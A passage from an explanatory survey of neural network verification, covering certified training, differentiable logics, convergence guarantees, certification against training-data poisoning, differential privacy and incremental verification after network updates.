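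Kaulen and colleagues add that a single pair of standard and certified accuracy figures summarizes a method poorly, because developers can usually trade one for the other by changing the settings. They compare each method's whole Pareto front, the set of results where neither accuracy can be improved without lowering the other. An automatic search tried 300 combinations of settings for each method on each benchmark.

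Older methods did much better than their published results. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CROWN-IBP gained nearly 6 points of standard accuracy over the best earlier figures, partly because training shifted gradually from ordinary to certified loss, a step later researchers had dropped as unnecessary. At 8/255 all the methods performed about equally well, and even plain interval training was among the best choices when standard accuracy matters most. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that methods have improved only marginally at larger distances since interval training began. Newer methods do have an advantage at small distances. SABR, which runs intervals over a small box around an attacked input, favours standard accuracy, while MTL-IBP gives slightly stronger certification.

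Researchers also commonly choose settings based on results on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues did this in their main comparison so that their results would be comparable with earlier ones. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 search with separate validation images, every front got worse. Each proof remains valid, since it concerns one image and one network. But certified accuracy is also meant to indicate how well the network will do on new images, and published figures overstate this.

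### Turning a formula into a loss

Certified training mostly targets local robustness, but engineers often have other requirements, which they can write as logical formulas. In *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026) give the example of a network that reports which faces of a die are visible in a picture. The formula requires that the network never report a combination that no real die can show, even if the image changes slightly.

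A differentiable logic translates such a formula into a number that training can lower. For example, the condition f(x) ≤ 1.5 becomes f(x) − 1.5, so lower values mean "more true". It is less obvious how to translate "and", such as when a network violates one condition by 0.3 and another by 0.1.

- The maximum is 0.3. Training then gets no signal about the smaller violation.
- The sum is 0.4, which gives a signal about both, but writing the same condition twice doubles its weight.
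- The average is 0.2. It also gives a signal about both and ignores repetition, but with three conditions the result depends on where the brackets go.

Varnai and Dimarogonas proved in 2020 that every choice has some such flaw. Write a∘b for the combined value, and suppose that repetition doesn't matter (a∘a = a), that brackets don't matter, and that a∘b strictly increases with each part. Let c = a∘b. Then a∘c = (a∘a)∘b = a∘b, so c must equal b, because a∘b strictly increases with its second part. Similarly, c∘b = a∘(b∘b) = a∘b, so c must equal a. All three properties can therefore hold only when a and b are equal.

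Flinkow and colleagues give up the rule about repetition. Their logic uses addition along with a smooth version of the maximum,

(1/p)·ln(eᵖᵃ + eᵖᵇ),

which approaches the true maximum as p grows. With p = 10, violations of 0.3 and 0.1 combine to 0.31, and about 12 percent of the training signal goes to the smaller one.

A low loss of this kind doesn't prove the formula, partly because the translation from formula to loss can be misleading. If the loss adds the values of two conditions, and one holds with 1 to spare while the other fails by 0.3, the total is −0.7, which wrongly indicates that both hold. The smooth maximum can instead indicate a failure when both conditions hold. With p = 10, two conditions that each hold with 0.05 to spare give +0.02.

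Training also trades off satisfying the formula against fitting the data. In the earlier example, the small network's target output was 3 at x = 1. If we add to the loss a penalty of λ times the amount by which a exceeds 1.5, the total loss is lowest at a = 3 − λ for any λ below 1.5. With λ = 1, training that finds this minimum ends at a = 2, which violates the requirement.

Finally, the formula covers every input in a region, but training evaluates it only at the inputs an attack finds, so a violation the attack misses adds nothing to the loss.

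Flinkow and colleagues therefore checked their trained networks with the verifier Marabou. For a robustness condition on MNIST, the verified share was 46.0 percent (±23.2 points) with their logic, at most 10.4 percent with the rival logic DL2, and 0 percent with the other rival logics and with ordinary training. For a Fashion-MNIST condition about confusing footwear with other clothing, the verified share was 97.4 percent with their logic and 31.0 percent with DL2. All the networks except the ordinarily trained ones had trained on the formula that Marabou later checked, or on some version of it.

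## What can be guaranteed about a training run before it starts?

A verifier checks a network after training, when the developer has already paid for the run. A guarantee given in advance could mean three different things:

- The training code computes the gradients it is supposed to compute.
- The run converges, which means that the parameters settle where the gradient is close to zero.
- Every network that the run could produce meets a specification.

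Correct gradients and convergence don't imply that a network will stay within a limit. When the small network trained on a target of 3, its gradients were correct and it was converging, but it exceeded the limit of 1.5.

### Code that computes the right gradients

Mistakes in gradient code are hard to notice because training often works anyway. Suppose a programmer forgets the ½ in the loss ½(f(x) − 3)², so that every derivative is twice as large as it should be. With step size 0.4, a goes from 1 to 2.6 to 2.92, approaching 3 faster than it would with the correct code. With step size 1.2, the correct code still converges, but with the faulty code the value of a swings further and further from 3.

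Programmers usually test gradient code by changing each parameter slightly and measuring how the loss changes. This is difficult when the loss is computed from random samples. Suppose a network adds random noise ε with mean 0 and variance 1 to a parameter w, and the loss is the average of ½(w + ε)². That average is ½w² + ½, so the true derivative is w. A program that draws one sample computes w + ε, which almost never equals w but has w as its average. A program that mistakenly treats w + ε as a constant computes 0. Telling these programs apart by testing may take many samples, and a real model has far more than one parameter.

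In *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* (2017), Daniel Selsam and colleagues wrote a training system called Certigrad in the proof assistant Lean, along with a machine-checked proof that its sampled gradients equal the true gradient on average. The proof covers stochastic computation graphs, networks of operations where some steps draw random numbers. Their main example was a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few noisy numbers and then reconstructs it. They describe the work as the first use of machine-checkable proof to develop a machine learning system.

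The theorem is about real numbers, while the program computes with floating-point numbers and leaves the heavy arithmetic to an unverified library. It also requires the loss to be differentiable, and a ReLU isn't differentiable at zero. Software normally sets the derivative there to 0, which can give a wrong answer even for a smooth function. For example,

max(0, w) − max(0, −w)

is just w, whose derivative is 1 everywhere. At w = 0, however, the usual rule gives 0 for both terms, so training that starts there never moves. Wonyeol Lee and colleagues proved in 2020 that, for nearly all functions used in practice, such errors are confined to a set of inputs with zero volume.

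More recent work covers more of the training program. George and colleagues' TorchLean, for example, lets developers define optimizers, data loaders and whole training loops in Lean.

### When the loss has to fall

Correct gradients don't guarantee convergence, because a step can be too long. The descent lemma, the standard result on this, assumes that the gradient never changes by more than K times the distance the parameters move, where K is a fixed number called the curvature bound.

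Let g be the gradient at the current parameters θ. Consider the loss at θ − tg as t grows from 0 to the step size η.

- At t = 0, the loss changes at rate −‖g‖², where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient.
- After moving a distance t‖g‖, the gradient has changed by at most Kt‖g‖, so the rate is at most −‖g‖² + Kt‖g‖².
- Adding up these rates from 0 to η gives the new loss:

L(θ − ηg) ≤ L(θ) − η(1 − Kη/2)‖g‖².

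The loss therefore falls whenever η is below 2/K and the gradient isn't zero.

For the small network with the example x = 1 and target 3, the loss is ½(a − 3)² and its curvature is 1, so the limit on the step size η is 2. Each step multiplies the error a − 3 by 1 − η.

| Step size | Error multiplied by | First values of a | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 1, 1.8, 2.28, 2.57 | falls to 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 1, 5, 1, 5 | stays at 2 |
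| 2.5 | −1.5 | 1, 6, −1.5, 9.75 | grows forever |

The lemma provides the shrinking quantity that a proof of liveness needs. As long as the gradient is longer than some threshold e, each step lowers the loss by at least η(1 − Kη/2)e². The loss can't fall below zero, so the run must reach a gradient no longer than e within

L(θ₀) / (η(1 − Kη/2)e²)

steps, where θ₀ is the starting point. For the small network with η = 0.4 and e = 0.1, that is 625 steps. The run actually needs only six, because the proof counts every step as if it made the least possible progress.

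A small gradient doesn't guarantee a low loss, since the run may have stopped on a plateau. The lemma also assumes that every step uses all the training data. Developers usually use a small random batch for each step, so the lemma's guaranteed decrease in loss holds only on average and is reduced by a term for the noise. With a constant step size, the noise eventually stops the loss from falling.

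### Curvature that depends on the parameters

The small network has a known curvature because its output is proportional to a. Most networks multiply parameters from different layers, which makes the curvature depend on where the run goes. The simplest example is

h(x) = c·max(0, ax),

trained on x = 1 with target 3. If a is positive, the loss is ½(ca − 3)², and it is zero wherever ca = 3. At such a point, the highest curvature in any direction is a² + c². This is 6 if a and c are equal, 10 if a = 3 and c = 1, and about 900 if a = 30 and c = 0.1. No single K covers every possible position, so nobody can choose a safe step size without knowing which part of the parameter space the run will visit.

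A run can also break the lemma's condition and still succeed. With step size 0.25, the curvature limit is 2/0.25 = 8. This example starts at a = 3 and c = 1.1, close to a minimum whose curvature exceeds that limit. The last column gives the curvature at the minimum that very short steps would reach from each position.

| Steps taken | Output | Loss | Curvature at that minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.30 | 0.045 | 9.8 |
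| 3 | 2.07 | 0.43 | 9.6 |
| 5 | 1.34 | 1.38 | 8.8 |
| 7 | 1.24 | 1.55 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 3.40 | 0.08 | 6.9 |

The loss grows more than thirtyfold before it falls towards zero. Each step multiplies a² − c² by 1 − η²r², where r is the current error ca − 3. Large errors therefore bring a and c closer in magnitude, which lowers the curvature until the step size is small enough for the loss to converge.

### The edge of stability

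Cohen, Kaur and colleagues found in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) that ordinary networks spend much of their training near this limit. They trained many kinds of network, using all the data at every step and a fixed step size η, and measured the highest curvature throughout. It usually started below 2/η, rose to that value, and then stayed at or just above it. With a smaller step size, it rose to a correspondingly higher value. Once the curvature reached the limit, the loss went up and down from one step to the next but kept falling over longer periods.

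Choosing a smaller step size in advance doesn't restore the lemma's condition for long, because the curvature tends to rise until it reaches the new limit. The loss also sometimes increases, so a convergence proof can't use it as the quantity that shrinks with every step.

*Self-Stabilization* (Damian, Nichani and Lee, 2022) explains why such runs don't diverge. When the curvature exceeds the limit, the parameters start to oscillate in the steepest direction. The oscillation changes the average gradient in a way that pushes the parameters towards lower curvature, much as it did for a and c.

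Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) turned this into a description of the whole path in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*. Instead of following every oscillation, they follow its centre. If S is the highest curvature and σ² is the variance of the oscillation, the average step is roughly

−η(∇L + ½σ²∇S),

where ∇L and ∇S are the gradients of the loss and of the curvature. At the edge of stability, σ² takes whatever value keeps S at 2/η. The second term then exactly cancels the part of the first that would raise S. What remains is the part of −∇L at right angles to ∇S, and moving that way can't increase the loss. So the loss at the centre of the oscillation keeps falling even when the loss of the actual network doesn't.

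That makes the loss at the centre a natural candidate for the missing shrinking quantity. Cohen and colleagues derived the flow by informal reasoning and showed in experiments that it predicts real runs accurately. A proof of convergence would still need a rigorous derivation and a bound on how far a run can drift from its predicted path. The result covers training on all the data at once. For random batches, Andreyev and Beneventano (2024) found in *Edge of Stochastic Stability* that a different measure of curvature, averaged over batches, settles near 2/η.

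A developer who needs a guarantee can instead change the training procedure so that every step lowers the loss. After each proposed step, the program measures the loss on all the data and halves the step size until the loss falls by a required amount. But this takes extra computation and rules out the long steps that seem to work well in practice.

### The boundary between success and failure

Knowing in advance which settings lead to convergence would also help, even without a proof that covers each one. The small network converges for every step size between 0 and 2. In *The Boundary of Neural Network Trainability Is Fractal*, Sohl-Dickstein (2024) looked for the corresponding boundary in a small network with one hidden layer. He trained it repeatedly, varying two settings such as the step sizes for its two layers, and plotted which runs converged and which diverged.

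In every configuration he tried, the boundary was fractal, meaning that it kept showing new detail as he zoomed in over more than ten orders of magnitude. The Mandelbrot set has a fractal boundary for a similar reason, since it is also defined by whether repeating a simple step makes a number grow without limit. Near the boundary, changing the tenth digit of a step size can determine whether a run succeeds, so no simple formula can separate the good settings from the bad ones.

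Training behaves predictably in large areas on either side of the boundary, and a guarantee remains possible for settings well inside the stable area. But developers often prefer large step sizes because they make training faster, and those are closer to the boundary. The experiments used very small networks, so they don't show how wide the unpredictable zone is for large ones.

### Bounding every network the run could produce

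The third kind of guarantee concerns the finished network. If the data, the starting parameters and the order of the examples are fixed, and the arithmetic is repeatable, a run has only one possible result, so the developer can train the network and then verify it. A guarantee in advance is useful when something may still change, such as when an attacker may have tampered with some of the training data (data poisoning).

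Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, propose a method called abstract gradient training. It applies interval bound propagation to the training run itself. Every parameter gets a lower and an upper bound, which are equal at the start. Suppose an attacker may alter up to n examples in each batch by a limited amount. For each training step, the algorithm then does the following:

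1. It bounds the network's output on each example, for all parameters within the current bounds.
2. It works backwards through the network to bound each example's gradient, once for the original example and once for the worst permitted alteration.
3. For each parameter, it adds up the upper bounds for the original examples and the n largest increases that alterations could cause, then divides by the batch size. It finds the lower bound the same way.
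4. It subtracts the largest possible update from each parameter's lower bound and the smallest possible update from its upper bound.

The proof is by induction, with the invariant that the parameters lie within the bounds whatever the attacker did. This holds at the start, and if it holds before a step, the bounds on the update ensure that it holds afterwards. A verifier can then check a specification for all parameters within the final bounds at once, so the result covers every network the run could have produced.

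An attacker who can insert any example could make a gradient as large as they like. To prevent this, the training procedure has to clip every entry of each example's gradient to between −κ and κ. Inserting n examples can then change each entry of the summed gradient by at most nκ. The guarantee applies only to a run that clips its gradients this way, and clipping may lower the network's accuracy.

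### Why the bounds keep widening

The same small network starts with a = b = 1 and trains with step size 0.4 on one example, x = 1 with target 1.2. An attacker may have moved the target by up to 0.1 either way. If y is the altered target, a step changes a to a − 0.4(a − y) = 0.6a + 0.4y. Each step therefore shrinks the difference in a between two runs by 40 percent, then adds 0.4 times the difference between their targets. Once training has settled, the true range of a stays within 1.1 to 1.3.

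Interval arithmetic treats the two appearances of a in a − 0.4(a − y) as if they could take different values. The upper bound on the new a uses the highest value for the first a and the lowest for the second. The range therefore widens by 40 percent in each step instead of shrinking.

| Step | True range of a | Interval bounds on a |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 to 1.12 | 1.04 to 1.12 |
| 2 | 1.06 to 1.19 | 1.03 to 1.22 |
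| 3 | 1.08 to 1.24 | 0.98 to 1.33 |
| 4 | 1.09 to 1.26 | 0.89 to 1.46 |
| 5 | 1.09 to 1.28 | 0.75 to 1.62 |

After four steps, the bounds still prove that the network meets the limit of 1.5. After five steps, they no longer prove this, although no attacker could get *a* above 1.3.

Shorter steps loosen the bounds in this example. With step size 0.1, the run needs about 19 steps to make the same progress as four steps of 0.4, and the upper bound by then is about 1.69. A single step of size 1 would give exact bounds. Long steps and short runs therefore give tighter bounds, and the experiments by Sosnin and colleagues reflect this. For handwritten digits, they used a step size of 5 and put all 60,000 training images in one batch, so three passes through the data made only three updates.

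Larger networks widen the bounds in other ways too. The algorithm picks the worst examples separately for each parameter, so it can allow for combinations of changes that no attacker could cause. Suppose altering one example could raise the gradient of the first parameter by 5 and that of the second by 1, while altering another would do the reverse. An attacker who can alter only one example can't raise both by 5, but the bounds include that case. The bounds also tend to weaken exponentially with the number of layers. Larger batches tighten them, because the same n altered examples make up a smaller share of each update.

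### Following the whole run exactly

The newer version of the method can account for how the training steps depend on one another. In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) write the entire run as one mixed-integer program, with separate variables for the parameters at every step. The solver must give each variable the same value wherever it appears, so the bounds can be exact.

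They tested this on a model with 10 parameters that separates two groups of points in the plane. It trained for 14 steps on 128 examples, and an attacker could flip one label. The table gives the total width of the bounds on the 10 parameters, with the running time in brackets.

| Method | One step at a time | All 14 steps together |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 339.7 (2.2 s) | – |
| Linear relaxation | 311.3 (66 s) | 207.7 (157 s) |
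| Exact mixed-integer program | 198.5 (290 s) | 15.3 (3,240 s) |

Analyzing each step exactly but separately removes less than half of the width. Nearly all the rest arises because the analysis does not track, from one step to the next, which combinations of parameter values can occur together. For each of the 10 parameters, some label flip reaches the bound, so no interval bound can be tighter than 15.3.

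In this case, only 128 labels could have been flipped, so the developer could instead train the model 128 more times and check every result. Sosnin and colleagues confirmed their bounds this way. The method becomes useful when there are too many possibilities to try. There are more than 10²¹ ways to flip up to five of 60,000 labels, and infinitely many ways to make small changes to the inputs. But the exact method took almost an hour for 10 parameters, and the number of variables grows with the number of neurons, examples and steps, so only the interval version has been practical for neural networks.

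### Certified results so far

The interval version has worked on small networks and on the last layers of somewhat larger ones. In the simplest test, a network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons predicts household power consumption from about two million records. The method still gave useful bounds on the network's error when the attacker could slightly alter every record in a batch.

In a test on retinal scans, Sosnin and colleagues took a trained network with two convolutional layers and retrained only its final part to recognise a further disease. Each batch contained 6,000 images, half of them from the new disease. If an attacker could mislabel about 600 images per batch, the guaranteed accuracy fell to what the network had achieved before retraining. Above that number, the certificate cannot rule out that retraining made the network less accurate. They also retrained the last layers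 of a network that predicts steering angles from road images, and the bounds on its error loosened quickly as the permitted change in the labels grew.

Sosnin and colleagues report that computing the bounds typically takes less than twice as long as ordinary training, but their own measurements range from about 1.3 times as long for the steering network to almost 10 times for the retinal scans.

On handwritten digits, deep partition aggregation, an older method proposed by Levine and Feizi in 2020, gave stronger guarantees than abstract gradient training in every comparison. It splits the data into separate parts, trains one model on each and takes a vote. A flipped label can affect only one model, so at most it moves one vote from the winner to the runner-up. If the winning answer leads by more than 2n votes, n flipped labels can't change the result. This argument needs no bounds on gradients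 and no limit on the length of training, as long as each model's training is repeatable. However, the method needed 3,000 models and about 20 hours of training, while abstract gradient training took seconds. The vote also can't protect against a backdoor attacker who changes the input at the time of use, which interval bounds can take into account.

### Guarantees that hold for any data

Abstract gradient training has to know the original data. Differential privacy gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on the data at all. Its purpose is to hide whether any particular person's record was in the training set. A randomized training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two data sets A and B that differ in one example and any set of networks V,

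P(M(A) ∈ V) ≤ e^ε · P(M(B) ∈ V) + δ.

Developers can guarantee differential privacy by clipping each example's gradient and adding random noise to every update. The proof adds up the privacy lost in each step, so they have to choose the amount of noise and the number of steps together before the run.

If V is the set of networks that violate a specification, the definition also limits how much altered data can raise the probability of producing one. Suppose that probability is 0.1 percent when training on the original data, with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. Changing one example can then raise it to at most about 0.27 percent. Each further change multiplies the bound by about e, so after ten changes it exceeds 100 percent and is useless. The bound also depends on the original 0.1 percent, which someone would have to establish separately, perhaps by training and verifying the network many times.

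### What each claim assumes

| Claim | Data | Step size | Run length |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gradients are correct | any | any | any |
| The run converges | fixed, and all used in every step | below 2/K, where K bounds the curvature everywhere the run goes | long enough for the worst-case rate of progress |
| Every outcome meets the specification (abstract gradient training) | known, with at most n alterations of a stated kind | fixed in advance | usually short, or the bounds become useless |
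| One altered example barely changes the odds (differential privacy) | any | any, if the noise is large enough for the clipped gradients | chosen in advance |

The third row also requires fixed starting parameters and a fixed order of examples. Sosnin and colleagues say that their method could drop these conditions but would then need more computation and give looser bounds. The third row's bounds describe the parameters at the end of the planned run, so one more update can take the network outside them. The proofs behind all four rows assume exact arithmetic, and someone still has to establish that the run took place as described.

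## Can a proof survive further training?

A verifier computes its bounds from particular weights. If training then changes those weights, the theorem is still true of the old network but doesn't cover the new one, which may or may not have the property. In the small network, raising a from 1 to 1.2 keeps it within the limit of 1.5, but raising a to 1.8 does not. A developer who knows only that the old network passed can't tell whether the new one would.

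The developer could verify every new version of the network from scratch, or reuse parts of the old proof to save time. The developer could also certify a whole region of parameter values in advance and keep the parameters inside it during training.

### Verifying every version

Running the verifier again puts no limits on training, and if the new version fails, the developer can keep using the old one, but verification can be slow. At the 2026 competition's limit of 116 seconds per problem, rechecking all 186 ACAS Xu problems takes at most six hours, which is fine for a monthly update. But Singh and colleagues say that one network usually has 10,000 to 100,000 specifications, and warn that verifying a large and varied set can take days or even years.

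Every gradient step produces a new network, so in practice a developer would verify only the versions meant for release. If a network learns while in use, the developer would have to verify every new version before using it.

### Reusing the case splits

Branch and bound spends much of its time searching for useful splits. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool, IVAN, that saves the splits as a tree. The root is the original problem, each split adds two branches, and the leaves are the cases the verifier closed.

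For an updated network, IVAN starts from the leaves. In the small network, interval bounds needed a split at x = 0, so after an update IVAN would bound the two halves without first trying the whole interval. It also removes splits that barely improved the bounds, and if it needs more splits, it favours the ReLUs that helped before. In one worked example, a fresh proof took nine bound computations. Starting from the old leaves took five, and removing a poor split reduced this to three.

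Reusing the tree is sound however much the weights change, because its leaves still cover every input and IVAN bounds each leaf again with the new weights. A badly chosen tree only makes verification slower. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes a method that stores conflicts, which are combinations of ReLU states that the verifier has ruled out. Unlike the tree's coverage of the inputs, a conflict depends on the weights, so a verifier would have to check it again after an update before relying on it.

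Ugare and colleagues tested IVAN mainly on quantized networks. The geometric mean speed-up was 2.4 times for classifiers of digits and small photographs, and 3.8 times for ACAS Xu. The gains came mostly from hard problems. On one digit network, the best case ran 43 times faster, while 83 others sped up by less than 20 percent. Coarser rounding reduced the benefit. Across the five image networks, total time fell by a factor of 1.9 to 4.4 with 16-bit weights, but only 1.3 to 2.0 with 8-bit weights.

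They then changed every weight at random by 2, 5 or 10 percent. The table gives the average speed-up. Values below 1 mean that IVAN was slower than starting from scratch.

| Network | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Digits, convolutional | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Photographs, convolutional | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| Photographs, wide | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
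| Photographs, deep | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

With a 10 percent change, a fresh proof would have been better for four of the five networks. Ugare and colleagues argue that even the 2 percent change is larger overall than the change from quantization or fine-tuning (further training on a new task). They may be right, but their main experiments don't include a network that had been trained further.

They also prove how large a change the old splits are certain to tolerate if only the last layer changes. For a limit on a single output, let m be the smallest margin by which the old proof succeeded in any case, and let η be the greatest possible length of the vector of values entering the last layer. The same splits then still prove the property if the change to the last layer's weights, also measured as the length of a vector, is at most

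m/η.

In the small network, a and b are the last layer's weights, m is 0.5, and η is 1 once the proof has split at x = 0, so the weights can move by up to 0.5. When training aimed for an output of 3 with step size 0.1, a moved from 1 to 1.2, then 1.38, then 1.542. The theorem covers the first two steps but not the third, which also breaks the requirement.

### Reusing intermediate bounds

Incomplete verifiers often bound the whole network in one pass, so they have no splits to save. Ugare, Singh and Misailovic (2022), in *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks*, save boxes of neuron values instead, which they call templates. Their tool, FANC, works as follows:

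1. On the original network, it finds boxes at a middle layer from which the remaining layers always produce the required answer.
2. For a new version of the network, it adjusts the boxes so that the new remaining layers also produce that answer.
3. To verify a set of inputs, it bounds the new network only as far as the middle layer. If the result fits inside a box, the proof is complete. Otherwise the verifier continues to the last layer.

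The median speed-up was 1.55 times on quantized networks and 1.48 times on pruned networks, which have had some of their weights removed. The largest speed-ups were 4.1 and 2.8 times.

A calculation shows why the typical gain is modest. Suppose each half of the network takes a second to bound and checking the boxes takes a tenth of a second. If 80 percent of the input sets fit inside a box, the average time is 1 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 1.3 seconds instead of 2. If none fit, the boxes slow verification to 2.1 seconds. Finding the boxes also takes time, so they save time overall only if there are many properties to check.

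Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) found in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* that reusing templates carelessly can slow verification, even for many properties of a single unchanged network. Their tool FastCert chooses which layers should have templates and uses none if they are unlikely to help. It was on average 1.3 times as fast as an existing way of reusing templates. In one test on digits with interval bounds, Das and colleagues raised the share of input sets that fitted a template from 28.7 to 92.0 percent, but the speed-up over using no templates rose only from 1.02 to 1.40.

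### Certifying a region in advance

IVAN and FANC shorten the check needed after an update. To avoid the check entirely, the developer has to prove the property for the new parameters before knowing what they will be.

In *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021), Wei and Liu propose replacing each weight with an interval and verifying this "interval neural network". The verification result covers every update that keeps all the weights inside their intervals. Wider intervals leave more room for training but loosen the bounds.

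Elmecker-Plakolm and Fasterling look for the largest region that still passes. They start from a function φ(θ, x, y) that measures how badly a network with parameters θ does on input x when the correct answer is y. A *locally invariant domain* is a connected set T of parameter values that contains the current ones and satisfies

E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ for every θ′ in T.

E denotes the average over the old task's data distribution, and δ is the highest acceptable average. In the experiments, φ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so δ = 0.1 requires at least 90 percent accuracy.

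If training can never move the parameters out of T, the requirement holds for any new data, even data an attacker chose. "The parameters are in T" is then an invariant of the training loop, so the requirement holds after any number of steps, whereas the bounds from abstract gradient training usually widened with every step. A region that contains only the current parameters also meets the definition, but it doesn't allow training to change them.

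The small network can illustrate this with its usual limit of 1.5. Start from a = b = 0.5. The exact safe set contains every pair in which neither weight exceeds 1.5. Now let a range from 0 to A and b from 0 to B. The interval upper bound on f is then A + B, so interval arithmetic certifies the box only if

A + B ≤ 1.5.

The box with the largest area has A = B = 0.75 and covers a quarter of the exact safe set for non-negative weights. Starting from a = b = 1 wouldn't work, because interval arithmetic can't certify even that single point. Splitting the inputs at x = 0 would recover the whole square up to 1.5.

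### Searching for a large region

Elmecker-Plakolm and Fasterling also use boxes and interval bounds, but they bound the network on individual labelled examples instead of ranges of inputs. Since every weight has a range, each layer has to multiply ranges by ranges. Suppose a weight lies between 1.9 and 2.1, and the neuron feeding it outputs between 2.8 and 3.2. The product lies between 5.32 and 6.72. Their formula works with midpoints and half-widths, because computers can then use ordinary matrix multiplication:

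- The midpoint is 2 × 3 = 6.
- The half-width is 2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 3 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.72.

This gives 5.28 to 6.72, which is slightly too wide but safe. Bounding a whole network this way takes at most about four times as much computation as running it.

As in certified training, the method then compares the correct class's lowest possible score with the highest possible scores of the other classes. If the correct class's score is still higher, every network in the box classifies that example correctly. The share of examples that pass this test is a lower bound on the sample accuracy of every network in the box.

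To enlarge the box without breaking the limit, they use a primal-dual search. It adds a price λ for exceeding the limit and works with the quantity

size of the box + λ·(δ − worst-case average of φ in the box).

In each round, the search raises λ if the worst case exceeds δ and lowers it otherwise, though never below zero. It then shifts the edges of the box in the direction that increases the whole quantity. Accuracy changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so the search instead uses the probability that the network assigns to the correct class.

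In the small network, let the size be ln A + ln B and the term in brackets be 1.5 − A − B. The search starts with A = B = 0.5 and λ = 0, using step sizes of 0.1 for the edges and 1 for the multiplier λ. The edges overshoot to about 0.99, then the rising λ pushes them back until they settle at 0.75. A search that stopped during the overshoot would return an unsafe box, so Elmecker-Plakolm and Fasterling compute a separate certificate afterwards, using the real accuracy.

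The main earlier method, InterContiNet (Wolczyk et al., 2022), starts with a large box and shrinks it until the network is accurate enough throughout the box, without trying to find the largest such box. According to Elmecker-Plakolm and Fasterling, its boxes often collapse to almost nothing. They point out that its published learning rates range from 1,000 down to 10⁻²⁰, a sign of numerical instability.

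### Training inside the region

After each training step, the program projects the parameters back onto the box by moving any weight outside its interval to the nearest end. Suppose the small network starts at a = b = 0.5 and trains on x = 1 with target 1 and step size 0.4. Without the box, a moves to 0.7, then 0.82, and approaches 1. With the box, the program moves a back from 0.82 to 0.75 after the second step, and a stays there. The output is wrong by 0.25, although the requirement would allow the correct answer.

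A box with A = 1 and B = 0.5 would avoid this, because interval arithmetic still certifies the requirement and a can reach 1. This box has a smaller area than the one with both edges at 0.75, but it leaves room in the direction the new task requires. Elmecker-Plakolm and Fasterling saw a similar effect in their experiments. The box kept growing as the search continued, but mostly along weights that hardly affected the output, and the most useful boxes appeared early. They therefore save boxes throughout the search and choose among them later.

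A small sample of data from the next task (a "lookahead buffer") helps much more. The method uses this sample to decide which weights to freeze while the box grows along the others. On handwritten digits, accuracy on the second task was 20 percent with an ordinary box and 73 percent with 82.5 percent of the weights frozen this way. Without lookahead data, the best average accuracy was 39 percent. So the method works far better if the developer already knows roughly what the network will have to learn.

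For a series of tasks, the program finds a box for each and keeps training inside their intersection. The intersection always contains the current parameters, but it can shrink with every task. A developer who has stored some old examples can instead compute a new box around the current parameters, which may leave more room for training.

### Results on digits and photographs

Split-MNIST divides the ten handwritten digits into five tasks, each with one odd and one even digit, and the network learns the tasks one after another. Elmecker-Plakolm and Fasterling used a small network with two convolutional layers and a dense layer, and computed boxes for all its weights. They tested three versions of the problem:

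- **Task-incremental:** the network knows which pair of digits it is looking at.
- **Domain-incremental:** it only has to decide whether the digit is odd or even.
- **Class-incremental:** it has to identify the digit among all those seen so far.

They compared the method with ordinary gradient training, InterContiNet and two heuristics that discourage forgetting but give no guarantee. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, and learning without forgetting (LwF) trains the network to keep its earlier outputs.

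In the task-incremental version, every method designed to prevent forgetting did well. In the other two versions, average accuracy fell as tasks accumulated. The certified method performed about as well as the heuristics overall in those two versions, and it preserved accuracy on the first task better in the domain-incremental one. InterContiNet's guaranteed accuracy was close to its actual accuracy, but only because its boxes had become so small that the network could hardly change.

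With 15,000 stored examples, the certified method also beat A-GEM, a heuristic that uses stored examples, on the class-incremental problem. The program computed a new box only if accuracy on the current task was below 65 percent. That is a low target for a task with only two digits, especially in the odd-or-even version, where guessing is right half the time.

Learning two of these tasks took 43 seconds with the certified method, 70 with InterContiNet and 16 with ordinary training. In Elmecker-Plakolm and Fasterling's measurements, the search for the box took 13 of the 27 seconds that the certified method added to ordinary training. That is less than half, though they attribute most of the extra time to the search.

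The photographs in Split-CIFAR10 required a larger network, ResNet18. The whole network was trained on the first task, but later updates changed only its final part, which the main text describes as a single linear layer and the appendix as a small multi-layer classifier. Either way, the convolutional layers stay frozen after the first task, so the guarantee does not cover updates to them.

In the domain-incremental version, accuracy was consistently higher than with the heuristics. The guaranteed minimum was lower than the accuracy the heuristics achieved, as expected, because the guarantee covers the worst parameters in the box. All methods performed poorly on the class-incremental version.

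Freezing the early layers avoids a weakness of interval bounds, which can widen with each layer. Suppose a network multiplies its input by one positive weight in each of ten layers. If every weight can vary by 10 percent, the output can fall to 35 percent of its original value or rise to 259 percent. In realistic networks, interval arithmetic also overestimates the range of possible outputs. A search that includes all the layers therefore tends to give the early ones very narrow intervals, which leaves them little room to learn.

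### Fine-tuned text classifiers

Elmecker-Plakolm and Fasterling also tested single updates to classifiers built on large text models. They froze five embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers, and trained one linear layer on top of each to recognise hate speech in the Jigsaw data set. They then computed boxes for each layer and trained it further on five other collections of hate speech.

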